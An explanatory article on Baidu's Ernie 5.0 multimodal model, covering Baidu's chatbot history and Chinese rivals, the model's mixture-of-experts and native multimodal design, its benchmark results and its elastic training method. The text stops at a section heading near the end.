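# Baidu's Ernie 5.0 and the competition among Chinese AI labs in early 2026

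## What is Ernie 5.0, and where did Baidu stand before it?

Ernie 5.0 is a large AI model from Baidu, the company that runs China's leading search engine. It can take in and produce text, images, audio and video. Baidu showed a preview in November 2025 and released the finished model on 22 January 2026. Baidu says it has 2.4 trillion parameters. A week before the release, it ranked eighth in the world and first among Chinese models on LMArena, a public site where people compare two anonymous AI answers and vote for the better one.

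That was a good result for a company that had started early and then fallen behind. In March 2023, Baidu became the first of China's big technology firms to show a chatbot like OpenAI's ChatGPT. Two years later, other Chinese companies' chatbots were more popular, and software developers abroad paid more attention to other Chinese models.

### Tokens, parameters and experts

A large language model is a program that takes a sequence of text and calculates which piece, or token, is likely to come next. It adds a likely token to the sequence and repeats the calculation, building an answer one token at a time. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. In a model like Ernie 5.0, which also handles other media, a token can represent a patch of an image or a slice of sound. Companies that sell access to a model usually charge by the token.

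Parameters are the numbers inside the model that determine the outcome of each calculation. Training adjusts them gradually to improve the model's predictions. A model with more parameters can store more of what it learns but is more expensive to run, and the count alone is a poor guide to quality. Ernie 5.0 is very large by this measure. The Stack, a technology news site, noted at its release that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not shared the sizes of their recent closed models, and that outside estimates ran from 200 billion to 1.8 trillion parameters. Baidu's figure is above that range, but the comparison is weak because Baidu reported its own number and the others are outside guesses.

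Using all 2.4 trillion parameters for every token would be very slow and costly. Ernie 5.0 avoids this with a mixture of experts, a design that splits much of the model into many small networks, called experts. For each token, a component called the router picks a few experts to use while the others stay idle. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) states that less than 3% of the model is active at any moment. Three per cent of 2.4 trillion is 72 billion, so each token takes at most about as much computation as it would in a conventional model with 72 billion parameters.

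The design saves computation but not memory. Any expert may be needed for the next token, so Baidu's machines have to keep all of them in memory. A smaller Baidu model that uses the same idea, ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B-A3B-Thinking, has 28 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active (hence "28B" and "A3B" in the name). VentureBeat reported that it can run on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

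That smaller model also has open weights (roughly, its parameters), so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines, subject to its licence. The licence, Apache 2.0, allows commercial use. Baidu launched Ernie 5.0 as a closed model, so users send requests to Baidu's computers and the weights stay with the company.

### An early start with Ernie Bot

Baidu was founded in 2000, and its traditional business is search advertising, in which advertisers bid for places among the results and pay for each click. It also rents out computing power, runs the Apollo Go driverless taxis, and sells access to its own and other companies' AI models through its Qianfan cloud platform. In its results for 2025, Baidu (2026) reported revenue of 129.1 billion yuan ($18.5 billion), down 3% from the year before, and blamed the fall mainly on its older businesses, chiefly conventional advertising. Revenue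 from the products it counts as AI-powered rose 48%, to 40 billion yuan. So Baidu needed AI to make up for the decline in its older businesses.

Baidu has built models under the Ernie name since 2019. Ernie stands for Enhanced Representation through Knowledge Integration, and the Chinese name is Wenxin. Ernie Bot, or Wenxin Yiyan, is the chatbot that runs on these models. Press reports often don't distinguish the chatbot from the models. For example, the China Daily article *Baidu releases latest version of its Ernie chatbot* (Zheng, 2026) presented the new model as version 5.0 of the chatbot.

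Baidu presented Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared, and opened it only to invited testers. The supposedly live demonstration was a recording, and Baidu's shares fell 10% that day. They rose 14% the next day, after analysts at Citigroup and Bank of America tried the chatbot and gave it favourable first reviews.

Baidu opened its Ernie chatbot to the general public on 31 August 2023, after Chinese regulators approved it. The chatbot has to follow China's censorship rules. Journalists who tried it in 2023 found that it refused to answer questions about Xi Jinping and the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

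Baidu then announced more than 100 million users by December 2023, 200 million by April 2024 and 300 million by June 2024. These totals counted everyone who had used the service since it opened, including people who tried it once and left. They therefore show how many people Baidu could reach, but give little indication of how many kept using the chatbot.

From 1 November 2023, Baidu also charged subscribers 59.90 yuan (about $8) a month for the newer Ernie 4.0, while the older version remained free. Baidu says it was the first company in China to charge for such a service. In September 2024, it changed the chatbot's Chinese name to Wenxiaoyan and pitched it as a search assistant.

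### The companies that overtook it

Baidu had lost its lead by then. According to Bloomberg's *Baidu releases reasoning AI model to take on DeepSeek* (2025), chatbots from ByteDance and Moonshot AI soon passed Ernie Bot in popularity, while Alibaba's Qwen and then DeepSeek won more recognition among developers around the world. Baidu was therefore losing ground with both chatbot users and developers. Chatbot users care about the app and can easily switch to another. Developers choose a model to build their own products on, and many prefer one they can download and alter.

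Six Chinese companies matter most for the comparison with Ernie 5.0:

- ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes Doubao, a chatbot for the general public, and the models it runs on.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, develops Qwen, a large family of models, many of them with open weights.
- DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, became known worldwide in January 2025 for its open-weights model R1.
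- Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, uses the name Kimi for both its chatbot and its models.
- Zhipu AI, a Beijing company with roots at Tsinghua University, develops the GLM models. Its GLM-4.7 was the next Chinese model behind Ernie 5.0 on LMArena in January 2026.
- MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, makes language models as well as systems that generate video and speech.

DeepSeek did the most to change Baidu's course. Its R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering. This helps with mathematics, programming and other multi-step problems. According to Bloomberg, R1 shocked Silicon Valley by performing about as well as the best chatbots at a fraction of their development cost. Baidu built R1 into its search engine, an unusual step for a company with its own models.

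Baidu responded on 16 March 2025, two years to the day after Ernie Bot's debut, by launching Ernie 4.5, its new general model, and Ernie X1, a reasoning model that worked in much the same way as R1. It also dropped chatbot subscriptions. Bloomberg reported that every tier became free immediately, ahead of the planned date, but Baidu dates free access from 1 April.

Baidu also dropped its objection to open weights, at least for a time, when it released the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025. Robin Li, its co-founder and chief executive, had repeatedly called open-source AI a "wealth trap", according to ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026).

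Faster and cheaper "Turbo" versions of both models followed in April 2025, and Ernie X1.1 in September. Baidu (2025) said that X1.1 outperformed an updated R1 overall and matched OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In March, it had similarly said that Ernie 4.5 beat OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at generating text. Baidu made both comparisons itself. A high place on LMArena was evidence from outside the company, because members of the public judge the answers there without knowing which model wrote them.

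### From preview to finished model

Baidu released Ernie 5.0 in stages, and the versions differed. The finished model came out in January, ten weeks after people began using earlier versions.

Baidu unveiled the model on 13 November 2025 at Baidu World, its annual showcase, and opened a preview the same day (Baidu, 2025). Anyone could try it through Ernie Bot, though VentureBeat's reporter had to select it from a menu of models on the chatbot's website. Companies could connect their own software to it through Qianfan using an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The model accepted up to 128,000 tokens in a request and could return up to 64,000.

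Baidu priced the preview well above its older models. By VentureBeat's figures, it cost $0.85 per million input tokens and $3.40 per million output tokens, about seven and a half times the price of Ernie 4.5 Turbo. At those rates, a request with 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens cost a little over one cent. OpenAI charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5.1, which had come out only hours before Baidu's announcement.

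Baidu offered two previews from the start, a general one and Preview-1022, which it had tuned for text. The digits stand for 22 October. A developer who posts as Lisan al Gaib complained that the model kept calling outside tools while drawing graphics, even after being told to stop. Within hours, Baidu's support account replied that this was a known bug and that a fix was coming.

Another version, Preview-1203, appeared on LMArena in December. Pandaily's *Baidu’s ERNIE 5.0 Preview Tops LMSYS Arena, Surpassing GPT-5.2* (2025) used an older name for the site, and its headline's claim of first place is disputable. The result that drew the most notice in January came from a different version. The Decoder's *Ernie 5.0*, a news item on the release, reported that Ernie-5.0-0110 was in eighth place on 15 January. The label suggests that this version dates from 10 January. Scores from November or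 December therefore describe different versions from the one that ranked eighth, even where news reports call them all "Ernie 5.0".

The formal release followed on Thursday 22 January. Baidu's annual results listed it as the release of "an updated version of ERNIE 5.0", which fits a finished version better than a new model. Zheng reported that individuals could use it through the Ernie app and website, and companies and developers through Qianfan. The Decoder named the website as the only way to use it, but Zheng's broader account is probably right, since The Stack also described the launch as one for both businesses and consumers.

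On release day, Baidu had published neither the weights nor detailed documentation, as The Decoder pointed out. The main information about the design came from company statements: the parameter count, the share of parameters in use, and the claim that a single model handled every medium. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report*, dated 4 February 2026, came thirteen days later. It describes how Baidu trained one model on text, images, audio and video together from the beginning, whereas many other developers attach separate image or sound generators to a finished language model.

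## How does one model handle text, images, sound and video?

Developers usually train a language model on text first and add other media later. An encoder converts pictures or speech into signals the trained model can process, and a separate generator turns the model's output into pictures or speech. Engineers call this late fusion because they join the parts only after most of the language model's training is done.

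The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* criticises late fusion for two reasons. First, the generator has its own training goal, so learning to draw a hand, for example, does little to help the rest of the system recognise one. Second, teaching an already trained language model to handle a new medium often makes it somewhat worse at text, a trade-off the report calls the "ability seesaw".

Baidu trained Ernie 5.0 on all four media from the start to avoid both problems. Zheng reported that Wu Tian, the Baidu vice-president who launched the model, contrasted this approach with late fusion, which she said most of the industry used.

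Baidu calls its approach "native". Its documentation page for developers, *原生多模态* ("native multimodal"), also used that word for Ernie 4.5 when that model could return only text, with audio to follow. With Ernie 5.0, Baidu promised text, images, sound and video as both input and output.

### One sequence for every medium

A model that predicts tokens can work with any medium represented as tokens. But media differ greatly in size. A sentence is a few dozen tokens, while a photograph has millions of pixels. A sample picture that OpenAI published with GPT-4o's image generator shows a whiteboard with notes on this problem, including a proposal to model text, pixels and sound with "one big autoregressive transformer" (a transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models). The notes list the uneven flow of information across media as a drawback, and compressing the data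 first as a fix.

Baidu compresses each medium with a separate tokenizer, a program that turns raw data into tokens. One large network, the backbone, then processes all the tokens as a single sequence. Baidu trains the backbone on a single task, which it calls next-group-of-tokens prediction. A group is one token in text, a whole grid of tokens at one level of detail in a picture, and the set of tokens for one short slice of sound.

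For text, the model is also trained to predict several tokens ahead, which Baidu uses to improve and speed up its output. Baidu retrained its text tokenizer on UTF-16, a character encoding that uses two bytes for most Chinese characters, compared with three in the more common UTF-8. It also removed long Chinese phrases from the tokenizer's vocabulary when standard software could split them into words. Because Chinese has no spaces between words, such phrases would otherwise have filled the vocabulary with entries that rarely appear in text.

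Each token also has three position numbers, for time, height and width. A text or audio token has the same number for all three, so the fortieth token of a text is (40, 40, 40). For a visual token, the time number identifies the frame, and the other two locate the token within it. This lets the backbone locate a patch in a picture without a separate system for images.

### Pictures and video, from coarse to fine

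Many earlier models generated a picture like a page of text, one patch at a time from the top left corner to the bottom right. This is slow, and it works poorly for pictures because each patch has to fit the patches below and to the right of it as well as those already generated.

Ernie 5.0 starts with a very coarse version of the whole picture and adds detail in rounds. Each round uses a finer grid, and the model predicts all the tokens in that grid at once. Baidu calls this next-scale prediction. Take a picture whose finest grid has 16 rows of 16 tokens. Patch by patch, the model would need 256 predictions in a row. With grids of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 tokens, it predicts 341 tokens in all but needs only five rounds. (These sizes are an example, since Baidu has not published the ones in Ernie 5.0.)

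Every grid after the coarsest holds corrections. The model adds up what it has predicted so far, resizes the sum to fit the next grid, and predicts what is still missing. Each position can draw on every other position in its own grid and on the coarser grids, but not on finer ones.

Baidu treats a picture as a video with a single frame, so the same procedure serves for both. In a video, the model completes one frame from coarse to fine and then starts the next. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VideoAR*, set out the mathematics. They work in Baidu's Ernie team, and Ernie 5.0 uses the method they developed. At each step, the model estimates this probability:

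p(grid k of frame t | all grids of frames 1 to t−1, grids 1 to k−1 of frame t, the prompt)

The vertical bar means "given", so the next grid depends on every earlier frame, the coarser grids of the current frame and the user's request.

The saving in time is large. Ji and colleagues tested the method on UCF-101, a standard collection of short clips of human actions. Their model with 926 million parameters produced a clip in 30 rounds and 0.86 seconds. PAR-4x, the best earlier model that also worked by successive prediction, needed 323 rounds and 11.27 seconds. The new clips also resembled real ones more closely, with a Fréchet video distance of 90.3 against 99.5. (This measure compares the statistics of generated and real clips, and lower is better.)

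A visual token in this system is a string of bits. VideoAR uses 48 bits per token, which allows about 281 trillion different tokens. That is too many for a model to choose from directly, so VideoAR predicts each bit separately. For Ernie 5.0, Baidu built a series of tokenizers with increasing numbers of bits and switched from one to the next during training. The model therefore learned a small visual vocabulary before a large one, which Baidu found made early training more stable.

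Mistakes tend to accumulate in such a system because each prediction depends on earlier ones. To counter this, Baidu flips some of the bits in the earlier tokens during training and trains the model to predict the correct continuation anyway. In VideoAR, the share of flipped bits ranged from 0 to 25%, and the range moved up by one percentage point with each frame because later frames contain more accumulated errors. In a short test run, this method modestly improved the Fréchet video distance, from 94.95 to 92.50.

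VideoAR was a research model. Its largest version, with 4 billion parameters, made four-second clips of 384 by 672 pixels at eight frames a second, which Ji and colleagues considered insufficient for commercial use. It could make videos longer than 20 seconds by using each clip as the start of the next.

Whether whole frames are the best unit for video remains open. Next-scale prediction began with an image model called VAR. *WALL-SS* (2026), a later paper on video, lists several descendants, among them InfinityStar, which predicts short clips instead of single frames. *Autoregressive Video Generation beyond Next Frames Prediction* (2025) compared several units and found that small cubes, each covering part of the picture over a short time, gave the best quality, speed and coherence. (Confusingly, its method is also called VideoAR.)

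### Sound in layers

Ernie 5.0's audio tokenizer cuts sound into 80-millisecond slices, so ten seconds of speech take up 125 places in the sequence. Each slice gets several codes, because one would be too crude to reproduce a voice.

The first audio code carries the meaning, including the words and speech sounds. Baidu trained the tokenizer to ensure this by matching that code to the internal signals of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. Each later code records part of what the earlier ones missed, such as the timbre of the voice and the rhythm and melody of the sentence. This method, called residual vector quantization, resembles the successive grids used for pictures.

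Baidu gives each slice of sound one position in the sequence, even though the slice has several codes. For incoming sound, the model converts each code into a list of numbers and adds the lists together. Ten seconds of sound therefore takes 125 positions. If each slice had eight codes and every code had its own position, it would take 1,000.

To produce speech, the model predicts the first code in one of its upper layers, feeds it back in and uses the result to predict the next code. It repeats this until the slice is complete. Baidu calls this next-codec prediction. A codec is a system that compresses sound and restores it. An audio decoder then turns the codes into a sound wave. Another input, the speaker embedding, sets the voice without changing the words.

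### From a prompt to a finished picture

Suppose a user asks for a red bicycle leaning against a blue door. Ernie 5.0 produces the picture in five steps:

1. The text tokenizer cuts the request into tokens, and the backbone processes them.
2. The backbone predicts the coarsest grid, which can hold little more than the overall colours and layout.
3. It adds finer grids in turn, each based on the request and on the coarser grids, until the bicycle has wheels and the door has panels.
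4. A decoder converts the accumulated result into a low-resolution picture.
5. A separate model, the refiner, turns this into a sharper picture at a higher resolution.

The refiner is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from an image step by step. Most commercial video generators and many image generators work this way. When OpenAI (2025) introduced an autoregressive image generator in GPT-4o, it noted that DALL·E was a diffusion model.

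Baidu added the refiner because large pictures need too many tokens. Doubling the height and width of a picture quadruples the number of patches. Baidu could fit only a limited number of visual tokens into each round of training, so larger pictures would have left room for fewer examples and made training less stable. It trained the refiner separately, on degraded low-resolution images and videos paired with their high-resolution originals.

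The refiner qualifies the claim that Ernie 5.0 is a single unified model. Baidu criticises late fusion partly because the attached generators have "non-autoregressive objectives", but the same is true of its own refiner. The refiner does have a smaller job than a generator in a late-fusion system, because the backbone has already determined the picture's content, layout and colours, and the refiner only adds the finish. Its contribution is hard to judge because Baidu has not published results with and without it. Baidu also does not state whether the refiner was on during its image and video tests.

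Ernie 5.0 also represents a picture differently depending on whether it has to read or draw it. The bits used for drawing lose fine detail, which matters when a user uploads a chart or a page of small print. For uploaded pictures, the model therefore replaces the bits with richer signals from two encoders. A convolutional network picks up local detail, and a vision transformer captures more of the overall meaning. A small module combines their outputs, four neighbouring patches at a time in a photograph, or 16 patches across four frames in a video. In Baidu's tests, the combination beat either encoder alone, most clearly on documents and charts.

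### Which experts handle which medium?

All tokens in the backbone share one pool of experts, whereas Baidu's earlier models routed different media separately. Ernie 5.0's router receives no label for the medium and chooses experts based only on the numbers that represent the token. Fewer than about 72 billion of the model's parameters are active for each token in any medium, including those in the chosen experts.

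A router can easily end up sending most tokens to the same few experts. To prevent this, Baidu's training method adds a small bonus to each expert's score, raising the bonus when the expert gets too few tokens and lowering it when the expert gets too many.

Even without labels, the router learned to separate the media to some extent. Baidu counted how often each expert was active for each kind of data in the first, middle and last layers. Some experts handled text, images, video and audio, while others specialised in one medium. The router sent images, video and audio to a narrower group of experts than it did text.

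Baidu then measured how far these groups overlapped. It listed the most-used quarter of the experts for each medium. For each pair of lists, it divided the number of experts on both by the number on at least one. In a layer with 64 experts, for example, each list would have 16. If two lists shared eight experts, they would include 24 different experts in total, for an overlap of 8/24, or 0.33. Two lists drawn at random would share about four experts, for an overlap of about 0.14.

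Text shared more experts with audio than with images or video, though its overlap with images and video grew in the deeper layers. Images and video shared many experts with each other, both when the model interpreted them and when it generated them. But the two tasks had relatively few heavily used experts in common.

That last result is in tension with Baidu's case for joint training. Baidu argues that understanding and generation strengthen each other, because a grasp of meaning keeps a generated picture coherent and practice at making pictures sharpens perception. If largely different experts do the two jobs, much of that benefit has to come through the layers that all tokens share. It may well do so, but Baidu has published no comparison with a similar model that had separate experts for each medium. The routing analysis therefore shows how the model divides the work, but not whether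 sharing the experts made Ernie 5.0 better.

Baidu also measured how evenly the router spread the tokens, using normalized entropy:

NE = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_N log p_N) / log N

Here N is the number of experts and each p is the share of tokens that one expert receives. With four experts and a quarter of the tokens each, the result is 1, the maximum. If one expert receives 70% and the other three receive 10% each, it falls to about 0.68. If one expert receives all the tokens, it is 0.

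For text, the model spread work evenly among its experts in almost every layer, and slightly less evenly in the last. Even the first layer was reasonably balanced, although some developers use an ordinary layer without experts there because they expect routing to be unstable. When the model interpreted pictures, the middle layers spread the work evenly, but the lowest and highest did not. When it handled audio or generated pictures, the balance fell in the lower layers, partly recovered, and then dropped again, unevenly, towards the top. Early in training, imbalance sometimes made Baidu's machines run out of memory.

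### How good were the pictures, videos and speech?

Baidu ran the tests in this part itself and published the scores in the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report*. The scores suggest that Ernie 5.0 can compete with specialised models despite its joint training, although results vary a good deal by medium.

Ernie 5.0 scored 90.1 on GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the objects in the prompt with the right number, colour and position. Alibaba's Qwen-Image scored 91.0, Google's Nano Banana Pro 89.0, ByteDance's Seedream 4.0 85.4 and OpenAI's GPT-Image 84.0. Baidu took the result as a sign of "high-aesthetic images", but GenEval does not measure beauty. The comparison is also out of date, because OpenAI has since replaced its image models more than once, and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) dates from September.

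For video, Baidu used VBench, which scores both the visual quality of a clip and how well it matches the prompt:

| Model | Visual quality | Match with prompt | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 (Google) | 85.70 | 82.49 | 85.06 |
| Ernie 5.0 | 84.40 | 83.40 | 84.20 |
| Wan2.1-14B (Alibaba) | 85.59 | 76.11 | 83.69 |
| HunyuanVideo (Tencent) | 85.07 | 76.88 | 83.43 |

In video generation, Ernie 5.0 came second overall, with the best score for following the prompt and the worst for visual quality. Visual quality counts four times as much toward the overall score, so Veo 3 stayed ahead. One might expect this pattern from a system with a very large language model at its centre.

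In speech recognition, the usual measure is the word error rate, the number of mistakes per hundred words. Ernie 5.0 did best on people reading aloud in clear recordings, especially in Mandarin:

| Test | Kind of speech | Ernie 5.0 | Best of the five rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISHELL-1 | Mandarin, read aloud | 0.31% | 0.60% (Kimi-Audio) |
| Fleurs, Chinese | Mandarin, read aloud | 0.83% | 2.20% (Qwen3-Omni) |
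| LibriSpeech, clean | English audiobooks | 1.16% | 1.22% (Qwen3-Omni) |
| Fleurs, English | English, read aloud | 3.14% | 2.72% (Qwen3-Omni) |
| WenetSpeech, internet | Mandarin from online recordings | 7.27% | 4.69% (Qwen3-Omni) |
| WenetSpeech, meetings | Mandarin conversation | 7.36% | 5.89% (Qwen3-Omni) |

On the two WenetSpeech tests, which are closer to everyday speech, three of the five rivals beat Ernie 5.0. The other two, GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini 3 Pro, had much higher error rates than Ernie did.

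The ranking changed when the models had to answer spoken questions instead of transcribing them. On SD-QA, a test of spoken factual questions, Ernie 5.0 scored 77.58 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 94.39. Ernie 5.0's base model had scored 86.44, so the later stages of training made it worse at this task. On CochlScene, which tests how well a model identifies surroundings from sound, Ernie 5.0 scored 82.77, ahead of all five rivals.

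Baidu tested Ernie 5.0's speech by having it read sentences aloud and measuring the word errors. The error rate was 1.35% in Chinese and 1.54% in English. Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni did a little better, at 1.07% and 1.39%, and CosyVoice 3, a specialised speech system, reached 0.71% and 1.45%. These figures don't measure how natural the speech sounded.

Baidu published no scores for music, sound effects or video with a matching soundtrack. In a separate project, Baidu researchers Ji and colleagues showed samples from VideoAR-Pro, which generates video and audio together, and called it a "preliminary internal prototype".

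### Was it the first model of its kind?

"To the best of our knowledge", Baidu's researchers write, Ernie 5.0 is the first "production-scale" unified autoregressive model, among those publicly disclosed, to have a trillion parameters and both understand and generate several media. When the preview came out, joint training was still "a relatively fresh approach", according to *Baidu’s Multimodal Bids*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

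But OpenAI had described something similar more than a year earlier. Its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes GPT-4o as an "autoregressive omni model" that uses a single neural network to accept text, audio, images and video and to produce text, audio and images. OpenAI released the image generator in March 2025, and its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes the generator as embedded deep in the model's architecture. Hundreds of millions of people had access to ChatGPT by then, so GPT-4o was in production in the ordinary sense.

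The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) trained another precursor, *Emu3.5*, on more than 10 trillion tokens of video frames and transcripts, using a single next-token prediction objective. It generates text and images in a single sequence, but not sound.

Two differences remain in Baidu's favour. Ernie 5.0 can also output video, which OpenAI did not claim for GPT-4o. Baidu also disclosed that the model has more than a trillion parameters, whereas OpenAI has not shared such figures for its recent closed models, so outsiders cannot check whether GPT-4o was as large. Baidu's claim can stand as worded because it covers only publicly disclosed models. Shortening it to "the first unified multimodal model" would be wrong, since GPT-4o has a better claim to that description.

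## How was it trained, and what does elastic training give?

Baidu trained Ernie 5.0 in two phases. During pre-training, the model learned to predict tokens in a large collection of text, images, video and sound. During post-training, it learned to follow instructions and solve problems step by step.

The unusual part of pre-training is what Baidu calls elastic training, which lets it cut smaller working models out of the large one. In Baidu's main test, a model with about a third of the parameters scored almost as well as the full one. The test doesn't show how much of that success came from elastic training.

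### Pre-training on longer and longer contexts

The training text came from web pages, books, scientific publications, code and structured knowledge sources, in many languages. Baidu also collected images, videos and audio recordings paired with text, along with sequences that mix several media. It filtered out poor and unsafe material and removed duplicates, which models tend to memorise. According to the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report*, it also kept the questions from standard tests out of the training data. A model trained on those questions can score well without being able to solve new ones.

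Baidu pre-trained the model in stages with increasingly long contexts. The context is everything the model can take into account at once. It was up to 8,000 tokens long at first, then 32,000 and finally 128,000, the preview's limit. Long contexts take a lot of computation because the model relates each token to the earlier ones, so doubling the length requires about four times as much of that work. Starting with short contexts let the model learn most of what it knows with less computation.

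Baidu also varied the learning rate, which determines how far each update moves the parameters. It rose from zero to 0.0001 over the first 2,000 updates and stayed there for the rest of the 8,000-token stage. During the two longer-context stages, it fell gradually to 0.00001 so that late updates would refine the model without undoing earlier learning. Each update used 14 million tokens at first and 56 million later.

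Several other settings kept the training stable:

- Baidu chose a system for encoding token positions that could already cope with long contexts, so it did not have to change the system between stages.
- It rescaled the errors on text, images, video and sound to a similar range, so that no single medium dominated the updates.
- In the longer stages, it made the adjustments that balance the experts ten times smaller, because larger ones had caused the balance to swing back and forth.

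Baidu trained Ernie 5.0 on PaddlePaddle, its own software for building and training neural networks. The model is far too big for one chip, so Baidu split the layers into 12 successive groups, spread the experts over 64 chips and shared individual calculations among four. Each of the 12 groups needs 64 chips for its experts, which implies at least 768 in total. Baidu probably used many more, because it also trained copies of the model side by side on different data.

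Memory was constantly short, so Baidu stored many of the numbers in 8 bits each, and its software moved some intermediate results elsewhere when a chip ran out of space. The tokenizers for the different media ran on separate machines from the backbone because their workloads varied too much to share its chips efficiently. Baidu also wrote FlashMask, a program that controls which tokens can draw on which others, because the rules differ between text and pictures. Baidu says FlashMask made training as a whole more than 20% faster.

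### What did Baidu leave out?

Baidu described its training methods in detail but not the scale of the training. It said the training data comprised "trillions of text tokens and multimodal instances", without giving an exact count or the share of each medium. It also didn't disclose the number of updates, which outsiders could have multiplied by the 56 million tokens in each update to estimate the total.

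Without the token count, nobody outside Baidu can work out how much computation the training took either. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per active parameter per training token. With at most 72 billion active parameters, each trillion tokens would take up to about 4.3 × 10²³ operations. "Trillions" could mean five trillion or fifty trillion, so an estimate for the whole run could be off by a factor of ten. The figure of 2.4 trillion parameters comes from the January launch, where Zheng reported it, not from the technical report.

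Baidu did not name the chips it used to train Ernie 5.0. It mentioned "GPU nodes" and a memory system built on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its processors, which suggests that Baidu used Nvidia chips for at least part of the training. For the previous generation, however, Baidu's guide *ERNIE-4.5-300B-A47B Pre-Training* specifies Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market, and describes a training run on 2,016 of them.

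It matters which chips trained Ernie 5.0 because Baidu designs its own Kunlun chips, and American export controls limit what it can buy from Nvidia. On the day Baidu unveiled the Ernie 5.0 preview, its executive vice-president Shen Dou said that a cluster of 5,000 Kunlun P800 cards had trained a multimodal model. Yicai's *Baidu to Launch Next-Gen AI Chip Next Year*, which reported the speech, did not name the model. Six months later, according to a news flash reposted by Coinlive, Shen said that a Kunlun cluster had trained an important version of Ernie 5.1. Neither statement establishes which chips trained Ernie 5.0.

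### Several models from one training run

A company often needs the same model in several sizes. The largest gives the best answers, but a smaller one is cheaper and may be good enough for most requests. The company can train each size separately and pay for pre-training each time. Or it can train the large model first and compress it, either by removing parts of it (pruning) or by training a small model to imitate it (distillation). Pruning and distillation each require an extra stage of work for every new size.

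With elastic training, Baidu trained the smaller models inside the large one. Most of the time, it updated the whole network. At other times, it switched part of the network off and trained what remained, so the model learned to work with parts missing. Baidu did this in three ways:

| What Baidu varied | Full setting | Reduced setting | What a smaller model saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth: the number of layers | 75% of the time | 25% | Memory and computation |
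| Width: the number of experts available in each layer | 80% | 20%, with a random subset of experts | Memory |
| Sparsity: the number of experts used per token | 80% | 20%, with a smaller number picked at random | Computation |

The three complement one another. Using fewer experts per token doesn't save memory, but removing experts from the model does, even though each token can still use as many as before.

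If Baidu made the three choices independently, the complete model was active 48% of the time (0.75 × 0.80 × 0.80). Baidu did not state whether they were independent, and it gave two different figures for depth. Its description of the method gives the 75/25 split shown here, but its section on experiments gives 80/20 for the small test model, and Baidu called that split "consistent with the configuration" of Ernie 5.0. With 80/20, the complete model would have been active 51% of the time, so the discrepancy makes little difference.

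The basic idea behind Baidu's strategy is not new, though Baidu calls the strategy "novel". *ShellElastic* (Jin, Kang and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to image-recognition networks, including one called Once-for-All, a name Baidu also uses for its method. A later design, MatFormer, applied it to language models by varying the width of one component in each layer. Other researchers made finished language models elastic through further training. Baidu's contribution was mainly to combine three kinds of elasticity in a mixture-of-experts model and to use them while pre-training a very large one.

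The method has drawbacks too. Jin and colleagues explain that switching between configurations changes the amount of work from one update to the next, which makes it harder to plan memory and coordinate thousands of chips. Their own design avoids this by nesting the smaller networks so that one pass through the largest gives the results of all of them. A learning rate that suits the full network may also be wrong for a narrower one. Baidu does not address either problem in its account of its training systems.

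### What did the small experiments find?

Baidu tested the three kinds of elasticity separately on a small model with 3.2 billion parameters, 454 million of them active. It trained the model on 250 billion tokens. The full version had 16 layers and 64 experts, and used eight experts for each token.

Baidu compared the versions by validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts data it did not see in training. Assuming the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 1.945 means the model gave the correct token a probability of about 14% on average (a geometric average), and a loss of 2.137 means about 12%.

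| What varied | Ordinary training, full model | Elastic training, full model | Elastic training, reduced model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 1.945 | 1.941 | 2.137 (12 of 16 layers) |
| Experts available | 1.957 | 1.964 | 2.218 (32 of 64 experts) |
| Experts per token | 1.945 | 1.969 | 1.971 (four), 2.003 (two), 2.175 (one) |

Elastic training did little harm to the full model. Elastic width raised its loss by 0.007, while elastic depth, which varies the number of layers, lowered it by 0.004. Baidu attributes the improvement to a regularising effect, since a network that can't rely on every layer may learn more robust patterns. But the ordinary model's loss was 1.957 in the width test and 1.945 in the other two tests, although Baidu describes the same default model in all three. That unexplained gap of 0.012 is larger than either effect, so both are too small to rely on.

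The reduced models differed more. Using four experts per token instead of eight barely raised the loss, and using two still gave a loss of only 2.003. Removing a quarter of the layers or half of the experts raised the loss much more. Baidu describes the effect of removing half of the experts as "minor performance fluctuations", but the increase of 0.254 was the largest in the table.

Varying the number of experts per token raised the full model's loss from 1.945 to 1.969. *Smoothing the Top-k Exposure Boundary for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found the opposite effect in a model that varied between six and ten experts during training. When that model used the standard eight, its loss was 2.6085 instead of 2.6465, and its average test score was 42.9 instead of 41.3. A wider range, from five to eleven, helped less. Baidu varied the number from one to eight, so its model often trained with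 far fewer experts than usual and never with more. That may be why its loss rose, although the two models also differed in other ways.

Baidu may also not have needed to build in this kind of elasticity from the start. *Training Matryoshka Mixture-of-Experts for Elastic Inference-Time Expert Utilization* (2025) describes adding it to a 20-billion-parameter model that had already trained on a trillion tokens. The extra training took 80 billion tokens, or 8% of the original amount.

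Baidu's experiments leave out two comparisons. Removing four layers from the ordinary model would have shown how much elastic training protects against such cuts, and training a 12-layer model from scratch would have shown how much quality is lost by cutting one out of a larger model. Jin and colleagues made the second comparison for their own design. Their nested models came close to separately trained ones, which together needed several times as many training steps. That is encouraging for elastic training in general, but their design varies the width of the whole network, which Baidu kept fixed.

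### A model with a third of the parameters

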